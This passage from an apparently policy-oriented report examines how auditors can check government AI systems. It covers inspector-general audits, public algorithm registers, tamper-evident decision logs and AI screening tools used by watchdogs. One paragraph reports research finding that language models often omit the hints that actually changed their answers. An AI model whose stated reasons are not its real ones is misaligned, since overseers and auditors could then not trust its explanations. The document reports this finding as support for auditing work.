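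### Auditing paperwork and auditing behaviour

None of these audits appears to have tested a system's outputs. The Agriculture inspectors reviewed documents and interviewed officials. The tax auditors compared the IRS's records with the memo, and GAO relied largely on a survey for its findings about individual projects. The VA inspectors came closest. They read prompts and looked for reports of harm, but they did not run the prompts and check the answers. To show that errors were likely, they cited an outside study in which an AI tool invented material at a rate of 1.5%. Of those inventions, 44% were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. VA GPT's rate could be higher or lower.

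An audit of paperwork asks whether an agency did what the rules require and kept a record of it. An audit of behaviour asks what the system actually does. Most of the memo's practices allow for both:

| Practice | Paperwork question | Behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Is there a test report? | Repeat some of the tests and add new cases |
| Data quality | Did anyone record a check? | Compare records in the warehouse with the source systems |
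| Monitoring | Is there a plan, and someone in charge of it? | Measure the error rate in recent cases |
| Human oversight | Must staff review the output? | Put known errors into practice cases and count how many staff catch |
| Appeals | Is there a procedure? | Check whether a successful appeal led the agency to correct similar cases |

Some of these tests would take fairly little work. If the tax auditors had drawn 300 records at random from the warehouse and all of them had matched the source systems, they could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records were wrong (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The VA inspectors could have made up consultations, run the most popular shared prompts on them and asked clinicians to mark the mistakes. Judging a clinical note takes more skill than matching two records, but the VA IG already has a team for healthcare inspections.

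In an earlier audit, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration assessed how effectively two IRS divisions used AI models to select returns for examination. It recommended that the agency use examination results to monitor and improve the models, according to Accounting Today. For example, if examiners found errors in 60% of the returns a model picked and in 40% of returns picked at random, the model would be useful. If the two rates were the same, the IRS could save the money it spends on the model. The inspector general's official entry still lists the recommendation to use these results as open.

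An auditor may also find that an agency never collected data on its system's results. According to MeriTalk, the same IG reported in June 2026 that the IRS had expanded its chat services for taxpayers without reliable data on how well they worked.

Auditors have good reasons to begin with paperwork. Checking documents let one team cover all 82 uses at Agriculture, and a missing authorisation is much harder to dispute than a judgement about accuracy. A later auditor would also need the documents to test the system. But Paul Light criticised this kind of compliance checking. The IRS will satisfy this audit if it completes all five assessments, even if one of the models makes poor selections.

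### Critical reports from offices under pressure

After the 2025 dismissals, former advisers to the secretaries of Agriculture and Veterans Affairs became those departments' inspectors general. Their offices nevertheless published reports that embarrassed the departments, which is evidence that the staff can still do work that is critical of them.

The auditors were applying a rule signed by Trump's own budget director, which makes it difficult to call their criticism partisan. Most of their findings also concerned technology offices, not the president's policies. The VA report went a little further, finding that the drive to reduce barriers to innovation had influenced decisions about oversight. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* (2026) connects this finding to the language of M-25-21. But the VA's IG still used the memo's requirements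 to argue for more safeguards.

These reports therefore provide little evidence of whether an IG could be as critical of AI that is central to the president's programme. Immigration enforcement would be a harder test, because the memo presumes that AI used for risk assessments of people seeking entry or asylum is high-impact. The Homeland Security IG would first have to regain access to the databases that he says officials have closed to him.

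## Public registers of government algorithms

The inspectors who audited AI at the Agriculture Department chose their cases from the department's own list of AI uses. Many public bodies now publish such lists, usually called algorithm registers or AI inventories. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers in September 2020, and by 2024 an international survey had found 69 active registers, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026).

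Most national governments still seem to have no public register of the algorithms they use. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government. Only three countries required agencies to contribute to a national list, and ten more had a voluntary one.

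The main argument for registers is that auditors cannot examine systems they do not know about. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Only four confirmed that they did so, and ten did not mention it, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. One agency stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, although a legal document showed that software calculated the fees in its online portal. The search took place more than two years after the Robodebt inquiry told departments to explain their automated systems in plain language.

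| Register | Who must register | What the public cannot see | How full it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal agencies outside defence and intelligence | National security systems, most research, and entries that agencies withhold | 3,611 uses |
| United Kingdom | Central departments, and related bodies that serve the public | Anything exempt under freedom of information law | 136 records by August 2026 |
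| Netherlands | Nobody at first, as registration began as voluntary | Whatever organisations leave out | 5% of the AI systems in a 2024 survey |
| European Union | Suppliers of high-risk AI, and public bodies that use it | Policing, migration, asylum and border systems | Main high-risk duties do not apply until 2027 and 2028 |

### The American inventory

According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the White House budget office's combined inventory for 2025, last updated in April 2026, lists 3,611 AI uses, 445 of which agencies labelled high-impact. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* reports that only 1,818 were in full or pilot use. Most of the others were still in development or already retired.

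Each entry gives the AI's purpose, outputs, supplier and data, and whether it uses personal information. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires agencies to answer nine further questions about safeguards, such as whether people can appeal, but only for high-impact systems in full use. Agencies may also report 20 common uses of commercial software collectively, including drafting documents and summarising meetings. They can report an office chatbot this way even if doctors use it to write clinical notes, unless they label the clinical use high-impact.

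Agencies may withhold entries on the same grounds as under freedom of information law, but not to avoid embarrassment or to conceal inefficiency or lawbreaking. This is a good rule, but each agency applies it to its own entries, and outsiders can't challenge the omission of a system they don't know about. The budget office reviews what agencies submit, though its guidance does not require anyone to compare the list with the software an agency actually runs.

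The growth of the list is a poor measure of how fast the government is adopting AI. GovExec reports that the number of uses more than doubled from 1,757, but *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 2024 file with 2,133 entries, which makes the increase 69%. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had mainly changed what it reported (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the increase is about 51%.

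The inventory is also weakest for the riskiest uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. It also notes that the inventory does not account for AI that DOGE deployed.

Agencies can avoid the questions about safeguards by removing the high-impact label. Das and colleagues followed 272 AI uses that agencies had classed in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025, 44 of them (16%) did not get the high-impact label that had replaced those categories. For most of the 44, agencies gave no reason or only a stock sentence. Brookings matched entries more strictly and found 32 downgrades, including that of a machine learning tool that sorts threats for FBI field offices.

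Some of the downgrades may be correct, because the definition changed between the two years. But agencies apply the new definition inconsistently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement left off the label whenever the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, applied the label to similar uses.

These changes were hard to find because the 2024 file had no identification numbers and agencies often renamed their systems. Das and colleagues had to match many entries by comparing titles and descriptions. The budget office still lets agencies delete the identification numbers from their public lists. This makes oversight harder for no obvious benefit, since the numbers reveal nothing sensitive.

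### What the tax agency left out

GAO's auditors were able to compare the IRS's public list of AI uses with its internal one. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS had published 49 uses in December 2024, while its internal list contained 107. In June 2025 the IRS had 126 active uses, and 65 of them (52%) were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

A tax agency has good reason to keep some of this secret, since tax cheats who knew what raised a return's risk score could avoid it. But the IRS could safely publish the number of entries it withholds. The budget office already requires agencies to publish such a count for withheld systems that have waivers from the safeguards.

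The IRS's internal list was also incomplete. It had left out AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. The officials responsible for the missing tools told GAO they knew the IRS had rules on AI but not that the rules covered contractors' tools. The IRS began work on a system to detect insider threats in November 2022 but did not list it until June 2025.

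GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries. For example, more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. The team in charge of the list had lost over three-quarters of its staff in 2025 and suspended its quality reviews. It accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because it preferred a partial entry to none. That was reasonable for a team that short of staff, but such an entry gives an auditor almost nothing to check. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, which included better quality checks.

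A more reliable list could also have helped the agency's own staff. Two IRS units built separate AI tools to analyse the same tax form, and officials in one unit told GAO they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other tool sooner.

### What an auditor can learn from one entry

One entry on the IRS's internal list covers a model that the agency originally developed to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other units later began using it to choose returns for audits aimed at tax noncompliance. The IRS kept all three uses in one entry. If the entry answered the budget office's standard questions, it would give an auditor a start but leave many gaps:

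| Subject | What the entry would show | What the auditor would have to find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The problem the model should solve | Whether a model built for research suits enforcement |
| Start | One date | When each of the other two units began using it |
| Risk | One answer on whether it is high-impact | Whether that answer is right for all three uses |
| Data | A description of the training data | Whether the data resemble the taxpayers each unit deals with |
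| Results | The type of output, such as a risk score | The cut-off, the error rate and how often staff reject the model's choice |

The IRS told GAO that one entry was enough because all three uses had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries, and it has the better argument, because a model that works well for one group of taxpayers may work badly for another.

Some entries describe specific weaknesses. In its 2024 entry for ARGOS, a system that scores fraud risk, the immigration agency acknowledged bias in data collection and said the system might not work equally well across industries, according to Vota (2026), in *USA*. An auditor could start by comparing the system's error rates between industries.

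### The British standard

The UK's register lists far fewer systems than the American one, but departments have less room to argue that a risky system falls outside it. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool, in pilot or full use, that deals directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on decisions that affect people. A tool that only sorts or scores cases can qualify, even if a person makes the final decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the "principal basis".

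The duty covers central departments and related bodies that serve the public. Other public bodies, such as local councils, may take part voluntarily. Officials decide what to withhold by imagining a freedom of information request for the full record. They publish whatever they would have released, and publish nothing if they would have refused even to confirm that the tool exists. The policy warns departments against using suppliers' commercial secrets as an excuse to withhold too much.

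The government made the standard compulsory in February 2024, but records arrived slowly. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, and departments had added 53 of them in the previous 12 months. By August 2026, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* contained 136 records from 73 public bodies.

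Elena Hess-Rheingans, an official who worked on the rollout, told the Open Government Partnership that teams that agreed at a meeting did not immediately send in records. The government has since added the requirement to its controls on digital spending, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025). This gives departments a practical reason to comply, though mainly for systems that need new funding.

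By the end of 2025, departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified as of March that year. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* calls the result a "full picture" of algorithms in central government services. This overstates the coverage, because the exercise left out the related public bodies, tools that departments had failed to identify, and tools they had adopted since March.

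The service also analysed the records in March 2026 to see how well they increased public understanding and trust. Such an analysis can show whether the records are clear, but to find out whether anyone reads or trusts them, the service would have to ask the public.

### The Netherlands, the EU and Canada

The Dutch government launched its national register in December 2022. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found 5% of AI systems, or about 22, in the register. Even if all 22 had been among the 120 systems in regular use, the register would have covered fewer than one in five of those. Das and colleagues cite studies showing that Dutch organisations disclosed information selectively and managed their registers in very different ways.

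The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems and requires public bodies to register those they use. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section the public cannot see. Police have a fair argument for keeping some details from criminals, but decisions in these areas can deprive people of their liberty or their right to stay in a country, so someone independent needs to read the hidden entries. A national audit office's access to them may depend on its own legal powers.

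It is too early to judge how complete the European database will be. The 2026 Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, moved the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Canada has required more detail about individual systems. Federal departments must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for software that makes or supports administrative decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and higher levels require stricter safeguards. Canada announced its first federal AI register in November 2025, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026). Das and colleagues summarise an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which found that the register emphasised efficiency and technical capabilities and contained little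 about staff training or officials' own judgement.

### The case against registers

Critics object that agencies write their own entries. An auditor can test how much this matters by comparing the register with a second source, such as contracts. Suppose she draws 60 contracts at random from those she knows involve AI and finds 40 of the 60 systems in the register. The register then covers about 67% of contracted AI, give or take about 12 percentage points. If it lists 120 contracted systems, the true total is probably around 180.

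This method would miss free chatbots and software that staff wrote themselves, but it would suit the IRS, where about 80% of AI uses involved contractors. The agency already has contract software with an AI search function, which it had listed in its inventory. As of May 2025, its procurement office had no plans to use the software to look for unlisted AI.

Entries also go out of date. Das and colleagues cite a study of two German platforms that did not keep earlier versions of their entries or publish any requirement to update them. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identification numbers, saved versions and a reason for every change of label. All three would take little work compared with checking every entry by hand.

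An annual list would still be out of date for most of the year if a supplier updates its model every month. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that agencies keep a fuller dossier on each system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A large enough change to the model would require a new legal process. A register entry could state where auditors can find the dossier, so the agency would not have to publish sensitive details. The dossiers would take much more staff time, so it would make sense to begin with systems that affect people's rights or income.

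The objection that registers create a false sense of control is harder to answer. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and found that registers rarely have fields for appeals, risks, the legal basis or outside evaluation. An entry for Robodebt could have described its data-matching accurately without revealing that the debts were unlawful, and ministers could have cited the entry as evidence of openness.

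Governments could reduce this risk by requiring every entry to state which law permits what the system does and who outside the agency last tested it. An agency could still be wrong about the law, but its answer would be on record for an ombudsman to check. If nobody outside had tested the system, the agency would have to say so.

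## Logs that an auditor can trust

A register entry describes a system in general. To find out what the system did in one claimant's case, an auditor needs an audit log, a time-ordered record of actions by the system and its users. The agency under audit usually keeps that log, and the agency's administrators can often edit it or turn off logging.

### The dispute at the labour board

In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, a technology employee at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), alleged in a sworn declaration that DOGE staff had entered the board's systems in March. His lawyers sent the declaration to Congress in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). The board hears complaints of unfair labour practices, so its files include confidential details about people who want to form unions.

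Berulis says a senior technology official told him on 3 March that staff were to keep no logs or records of the accounts they created for DOGE. DOGE was also to get "tenant owner" accounts, which gave more access to the board's Microsoft cloud than the board's own chief information officer had. Someone with such an account can hide logs, send them elsewhere and, in some applications, delete them. The board already had roles for auditors that did not allow changes, but Berulis says using them was not open to discussion.

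Over the next few days he found a monitoring tool switched off and a large block of records missing. He also saw about 10 gigabytes of data leaving the case management system. The board's systems blocked more than 20 login attempts from a Russian internet address, apparently made with the correct password for a new account.

Some of this evidence is second-hand, and some may have an innocent explanation. The board's network team reported that its tools for analysing outbound traffic were missing or misconfigured, so the records the team could not find may not have been deleted. Berulis himself wrote that so many logs were missing that it was impossible to prove what data had left.

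The board's spokesman told NPR (2025) that DOGE had neither requested nor received access, and that an internal investigation had found no breach. Board officials later told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April, the day after the disclosure. Berulis says he saw DOGE staff arrive at the building with a police escort in early March, so the garage's visitor records might help settle part of the dispute.

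GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found no sign-ins in the months after the disclosure, but it also shows that little evidence remained for that period. In August 2025, before GAO asked to see the systems, the board deleted the two DOGE team members' accounts on individual systems, so GAO could not verify what those accounts had allowed them to do. For three of the seven systems they wanted to use, the team members had asked for access only verbally.

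beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) reproduces part of a Wired article that took the deletions to mean that the records of what DOGE had accessed were gone. That goes further than GAO's report. The team members needed their main network accounts to reach the other systems, and GAO could still check the sign-in logs for those. But the board could have disabled the other accounts without deleting them, which would have stopped anyone using them and preserved the evidence.

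The board's inspector general had begun investigating the March allegations by May 2025, and the investigation was still open in July 2026, according to the Wired article. The board cited the investigation when it refused a reporter's requests for records, according to FedScoop's *National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach*. The inspector general has six staff positions besides her own. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) records that the board accepted a $600,000 cut to her office's budget, when she had requested $2.3 million.

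An accounting firm hired by the inspector general had meanwhile audited the board's security from October 2024 to May 2025, a period that includes the disputed weeks. NLRB Office of Inspector General's *National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) found that the board had missed two 2023 deadlines for better logging and had postponed its yearly review of who needed high-level access. The firm still rated the security programme "effective" and gave the board's threat detection the highest mark. An agency can evidently score well on such an audit without the logs it would need to investigate its own insiders.

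A copy of the logs that the board's administrators could not alter might have settled much of this dispute quickly. The board should want such a copy as much as Berulis does, because it would help to clear the board if the board's account is true.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system, but the article lists what they must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd. Logs for those systems must show when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result.

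Under Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs "under their control" for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. An agency that rents software in a supplier's cloud may control very few of these logs. The Omnibus postponed these duties until December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as benefits and policing, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for systems they already used.

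A six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short. GAO's audit of the labour board took a year, and Robodebt billed people over jobs they had held six years earlier. Suppliers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so an auditor in 2035 might have a description of how a system was supposed to work but no record of what it did. A better minimum would be the time a person has to challenge the decision, plus a few years for audits.

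In the United States, a 2021 White House memo set levels of event logging and generally asked agencies to keep security logs for 30 months. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) rescinded it in May 2026, effective immediately. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), agencies must now submit logging plans that focus on continuous monitoring and on finding and investigating threats. The federal cybersecurity agency had 90 days to write guidance, and agencies then have another 90 days to submit their plans, FedScoop reports.

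The White House's aim of cutting red tape and costs is reasonable, since many agencies had struggled with the old rule. But CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* reports that at least one analyst fears the change will do harm. It also undercuts the labour board's inspector general. In April 2026, her list of open recommendations still included one that the board meet the 2021 memo's logging requirements, but a month later the memo no longer applied.

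Both memos are about defending networks. A security log may show that an account opened a benefits database, but not why the software refused a claim. Federal records law is closer to what an auditor needs, because it requires agency heads to keep adequate documentation of decisions and to protect the rights of the people directly affected. Agencies may destroy records only under schedules approved by the national archivist. But the law does not specify which parts of an automated decision an agency must keep, so officials could easily save the refusal letter and lose the model's instructions.

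### What one record should contain

The table shows a useful record for an invented case in which a language model helps decide whether a tenant still qualifies for housing benefit. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 482,113; 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 |
| Case | Housing benefit claim 55102 |
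| System and version | Claims assistant 3.2; model version of 1 February; benefit rules of 1 January |
| Inputs | February payslip and tenancy contract, with a fingerprint of each |
| Instructions | Standard prompt 17, with its fingerprint, and the model's settings |
| Tools used | Read the tenant's tax record at 10:41:52; changed nothing |
| Output | Income €2,410, limit €2,200; stop payments from 1 April |
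| Legal basis | The section of the benefits law that sets the income limit |
| Human reviewer | Officer 2207 opened the case at 11:05:10 and approved the output at 11:05:48 |

Suppose an auditor retrieves the payslip, confirms that its fingerprint matches, and sees that €350 of the income was holiday pay, which the law excludes. The tenant's countable income was €2,060, so the office should not have stopped the payments. The auditor can then search for every case that the same version handled and check those cases for the same mistake.

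According to the log, the reviewer spent 38 seconds on the case. Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that records like this cannot show whether a human review was real or ceremonial. That is true of a single approval, but an auditor would have good reason to be suspicious if the reviewer approved 200 cases in under a minute each and changed none of them.

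Solozobov proposes a similar record with six parts, and estimates that software that follows fixed rules can fill five of them completely, while AI agents can fill none because they split a decision among several models and outside services, each with its own records. This is one independent researcher's analysis, not a test of working systems. It seems too pessimistic for an agency that runs agents on its own computers, because the agency could attach the case number to every request an agent makes and have each database log the requests it receives.

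### How to make changes visible

A tamper-evident log is built from hashes. A hash is a fingerprint that a standard formula calculates from data of any length. One common formula, SHA-256, always produces a 32-byte hash. Even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

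To chain the entries together, the system calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

hash of entry 2 = H(entry 2, hash of entry 1)

hash of entry 3 = H(entry 3, hash of entry 2)

If an official later changes entry 2, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. But an official who controls the whole log can recalculate the hashes, which takes a computer seconds even for a million entries. The agency therefore sends its latest hash every night to a witness it does not control. If the agency later rewrites an old entry, the recalculated chain will not match the hash the witness holds.

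Checking a single entry in a long chain is slow, because the auditor has to recalculate every hash from that entry up to the one the witness holds. A Merkle tree avoids this. The system hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. The witness keeps the root.

In a log of eight entries, an auditor needs three other hashes to check entry 3: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. From these and entry 3 she can calculate the root and compare it with the witness's copy. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so checking an entry in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

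This technology is well tested. In the 1990s the company Surety began publishing hashes in the New York Times, where nobody could quietly change them. Since 2013, public logs based on Merkle trees have recorded the certificates that browsers use to check websites, which makes false certificates easier to catch. Estonia has protected some state registries with a hash-based system since 2012.

A dishonest agency could still keep two versions of its log and give a different root to each witness, so the witnesses need to compare the roots they receive. There should also be several witnesses, since Hungary and Ghana show how easily a government can gain control of one office. An audit office, a court and a foreign university could each store a year's nightly roots in about 12 kilobytes.

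The roots can show that someone changed or deleted an entry, but they cannot restore it. Restoring it requires a second copy of the log itself, which the agency's administrators must not have permission to delete.

### Proving that a secret rule was followed

Some agencies, such as tax authorities, have good reasons to keep their rules secret. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and five colleagues proposed a way to check such an agency without revealing the rule to the public. (Felten was one of the privacy board members Trump removed in 2025.)

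The method begins with a cryptographic commitment. Before making any decisions, the agency adds a long random number to its rule, hashes them together and publishes the hash. The hash does not reveal the rule, but the agency can no longer switch to a different rule, because the new one would not match the hash. The agency makes a similar commitment to the data it uses for each person.

For each decision, the agency then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here the statement is that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the announced result. Without seeing the rule, a taxpayer could confirm that the agency had applied the same one to her as to everyone else.

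Kroll and his colleagues also describe how an agency can select people at random. The agency commits to a secret number and later combines it with a public random number, such as a lottery result, so that no one, including the agency, can choose who gets picked.

All this proves only that the agency applied its rule consistently. Robodebt did that too, with an unlawful rule. An auditor or a court still has to read the sealed rule and check that it is lawful, as the proposal recognises.

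Researchers have since built working prototypes. Frankle and colleagues designed one in 2018 for secret surveillance orders by American courts, to let the public check that officials followed the procedure without learning whom they were watching. In 2024 a system called zkLLM could prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given result, but each proof took up to 15 minutes. At that speed, proofs for a million decisions would take 250,000 hours, enough to keep about 29 machines running all year. Newer methods are probably faster, but most agencies would find it simpler to keep good records and let an auditor rerun a sample of decisions.

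### What a log cannot fix

Even the best cryptography can't help if an entry was never written. Numbering the entries helps, and so does having the system record every minute that it is running, because an auditor will then notice if someone turns logging off. She can also compare the log with records kept elsewhere. If a bank's records show 10,412 stopped payments and the log has 10,398, she knows that 14 are missing. The auditors of the FBI's national security letters similarly compared the database with paper files and found letters missing from the database.

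A log can also preserve false information. The FBI's database listed the subjects of some requests as foreigners by default, and a hash would have shown only that nobody had changed the incorrect entries. Auditors still need to check a sample of inputs against the original documents or ask the people concerned.

The reasons a language model gives may not be its real ones. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are now old, but rerunning a logged case with one fact changed is still a safer test than reading the model's reasons. This works only if the supplier keeps the old version of the model available, so the agency should require that in the contract.

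Verma and colleagues count poor system logging among the obstacles to auditing AI. But detailed logs pose a serious privacy problem because they collect the most sensitive facts about people in one place, so keeping everything forever would be a bad solution. The agency can store the personal files separately and put only their hashes in the permanent log, which stays intact when a file has to be deleted.

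A plain hash of a nine-digit identity number is not safe, however, because an ordinary computer can try all billion possibilities within minutes. Before hashing, the agency should add a long random number to each item, store that number with the file, and delete both together.

Cost is a weaker objection to decision logs than to the network logs that agencies struggled with. A million decision records of 100 kilobytes each would take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk. Most of the expense would come from changing old software to produce the records and paying people to examine them.

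Finally, an agency can keep a perfect log and refuse to let the auditor read it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission kept GAO out of the systems that track user activity, and GAO rarely sues. Congress could require agencies to send GAO an encrypted copy of each entry as they record it, and have a court hold the key. The court would release the key on request unless the agency persuaded a judge within, say, 20 days that a particular entry should stay secret. GAO would then not have to sue to read the log.

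## Watchdogs that use AI to oversee AI

A department that makes a million decisions a year produces at least a million log entries, far more than any audit office can read. Some watchdogs already use software to choose what their staff examine, and some scholars want AI to check every decision.

### Screening tenders and pandemic loans

Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts screens public tenders with a program called Alice. The Comptroller General's office, the government's internal auditor, developed it, and the court later adopted it. Alice collects new notices from the federal purchasing website every day and searches them for signs of trouble, such as a condition that only one supplier could meet. It also checks companies against other government databases and emails auditors the cases that look suspicious.

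The main benefit is that the court can suspend a tender before anyone signs a contract, whereas an audit of a finished contract can often only try to recover the money. The total value of the tenders that agencies suspended or cancelled after an alert, which officials like to cite, overstates the savings. If an agency cancels a tender worth 10 million reais and reruns it for 9.5 million, it has saved half a million. Alice can't find what the documents don't contain, such as a secret agreement between bidders.

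In 2020 the US Congress created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of IGs who oversee Covid-19 spending. Its analytics centre combines data from several agencies. In 2023 the committee reported that applicants had used 69,323 questionable Social Security numbers to obtain $5.4 billion in pandemic loans and grants. It had checked whether each number, name and date of birth matched the government's records. Some mismatches may have been typing errors, but the government could have run the same check before paying. A 2025 law extended the committee's life to 2034.

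### The chatbot that sifts inspection evidence

Alice and the pandemic centre mostly look for patterns that an auditor can check quickly, whereas the Veterans Affairs (VA) IG uses AI on evidence that is harder to check. According to VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies for Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Memorandum* (2025), the office was already using AI tools to transcribe and summarise recorded interviews for its audits and investigations. Its developers test new uses on public data before authorised staff apply them to the VA's own data, and a committee monitors risks to privacy, security and data quality.

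By September 2026 the office was also using Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and inspectors' physical observations, according to *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026). In January, VA OIG (2026) had warned about clinicians using the same chatbot. TechTarget's *OIG found limited coordination, oversight of VA's genAI tools* reports that when the IG asked about safeguards, VA officials stressed "user-level responsibility", meaning that each employee should check the output.

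The IG's own use of a chatbot is less dangerous than a doctor's, because nobody's treatment depends directly on a summary of an interview. But inspectors also have to check the output, and invented quotations are much easier to catch than omissions. An inspector can search the transcript for a suspect quotation. If a summary of 40 interviews leaves out the one nurse who said that managers had altered the waiting lists, an inspector who relies on the summary won't know to look for her.

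The office could test for such omissions by having inspectors read 10 of the 40 transcripts, chosen at random, before they see the summary. They would have a 25% chance of picking the nurse's. If they did this in 12 inspections that each had one such omission, they would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.75¹²) of catching at least one, which should be enough to reveal a problem with the summaries.

### Screening a million decisions

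Suppose an agency makes one million decisions, of which 1,000 are unlawful. An auditor who reads 300 at random has only a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of seeing even one unlawful decision. If she uses a screening tool that catches 90% of the unlawful decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones, it will flag 10,890 cases. Of these, 9,990 will be lawful and 900, or about one in 12, will be unlawful.

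The table shows how much the workload depends on the rate of wrong flags, assuming a case takes two hours to check and an auditor has 1,600 working hours a year for this.

| Lawful decisions wrongly flagged | Cases returned | Share that are unlawful | Auditors needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,850 | 2% | 64 |
| 1% | 10,890 | 8% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 1,899 | 47% | 2 to 3 |

A large office might spare 14 people, but the labour board's IG has a staff of six. Reducing false flags would help her more than catching more unlawful decisions. Raising the share of unlawful decisions the tool catches from 90% to 99% would find 90 more of them, while cutting the share of lawful decisions it wrongly flags from 1% to 0.1% would eliminate 8,991 false flags.

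She can also draw a random sample instead of checking the whole list. Among 300 of the 10,890 cases, she can expect about 25 unlawful ones, enough to show which mistakes recur. With good logs, she can then search for every case with the same mistake. Combining screening and sampling this way is probably the best use of such a tool for a small office.

An inspector who reviews only the flagged cases learns little about the 100 unlawful decisions that the tool missed, which are among the 989,110 unflagged cases. She would have to read about 30,000 unflagged cases at random for a 95% chance of finding one of these decisions. Complaints from the public are an easier way to learn what the tool misses.

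A watchdog's screening tool should never trigger a penalty by itself. A wrong flag from Alice takes up some of an auditor's time, whereas Robodebt's wrong results became bills.

Screening works much less well against an official who deliberately targets a few people. Suppose a tax official picks 20 critics of the government for audits, among a million decisions about whom to examine. A random sample of 300 decisions has a 0.6% chance of including any of them. A tool that still caught 90% would flag 18, mixed in with about 10,000 wrong flags. Even 90% is optimistic, because the audits are unlawful due to the official's reason for choosing those people, and each critic's file may look ordinary.

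Starting with the people who might be targets makes more sense. If the agency normally audits 1% of taxpayers, we would expect it to audit about two of 200 people who recently sued the government. If it audits 12, the odds of this happening by chance are less than one in 500,000. People who sue the government may still be audited more often simply because their finances are more complicated, so the auditor should compare them with similar taxpayers. She must also keep her list of critics away from the agency, which could use it to choose targets.

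### Caputo's plan for auditable AI

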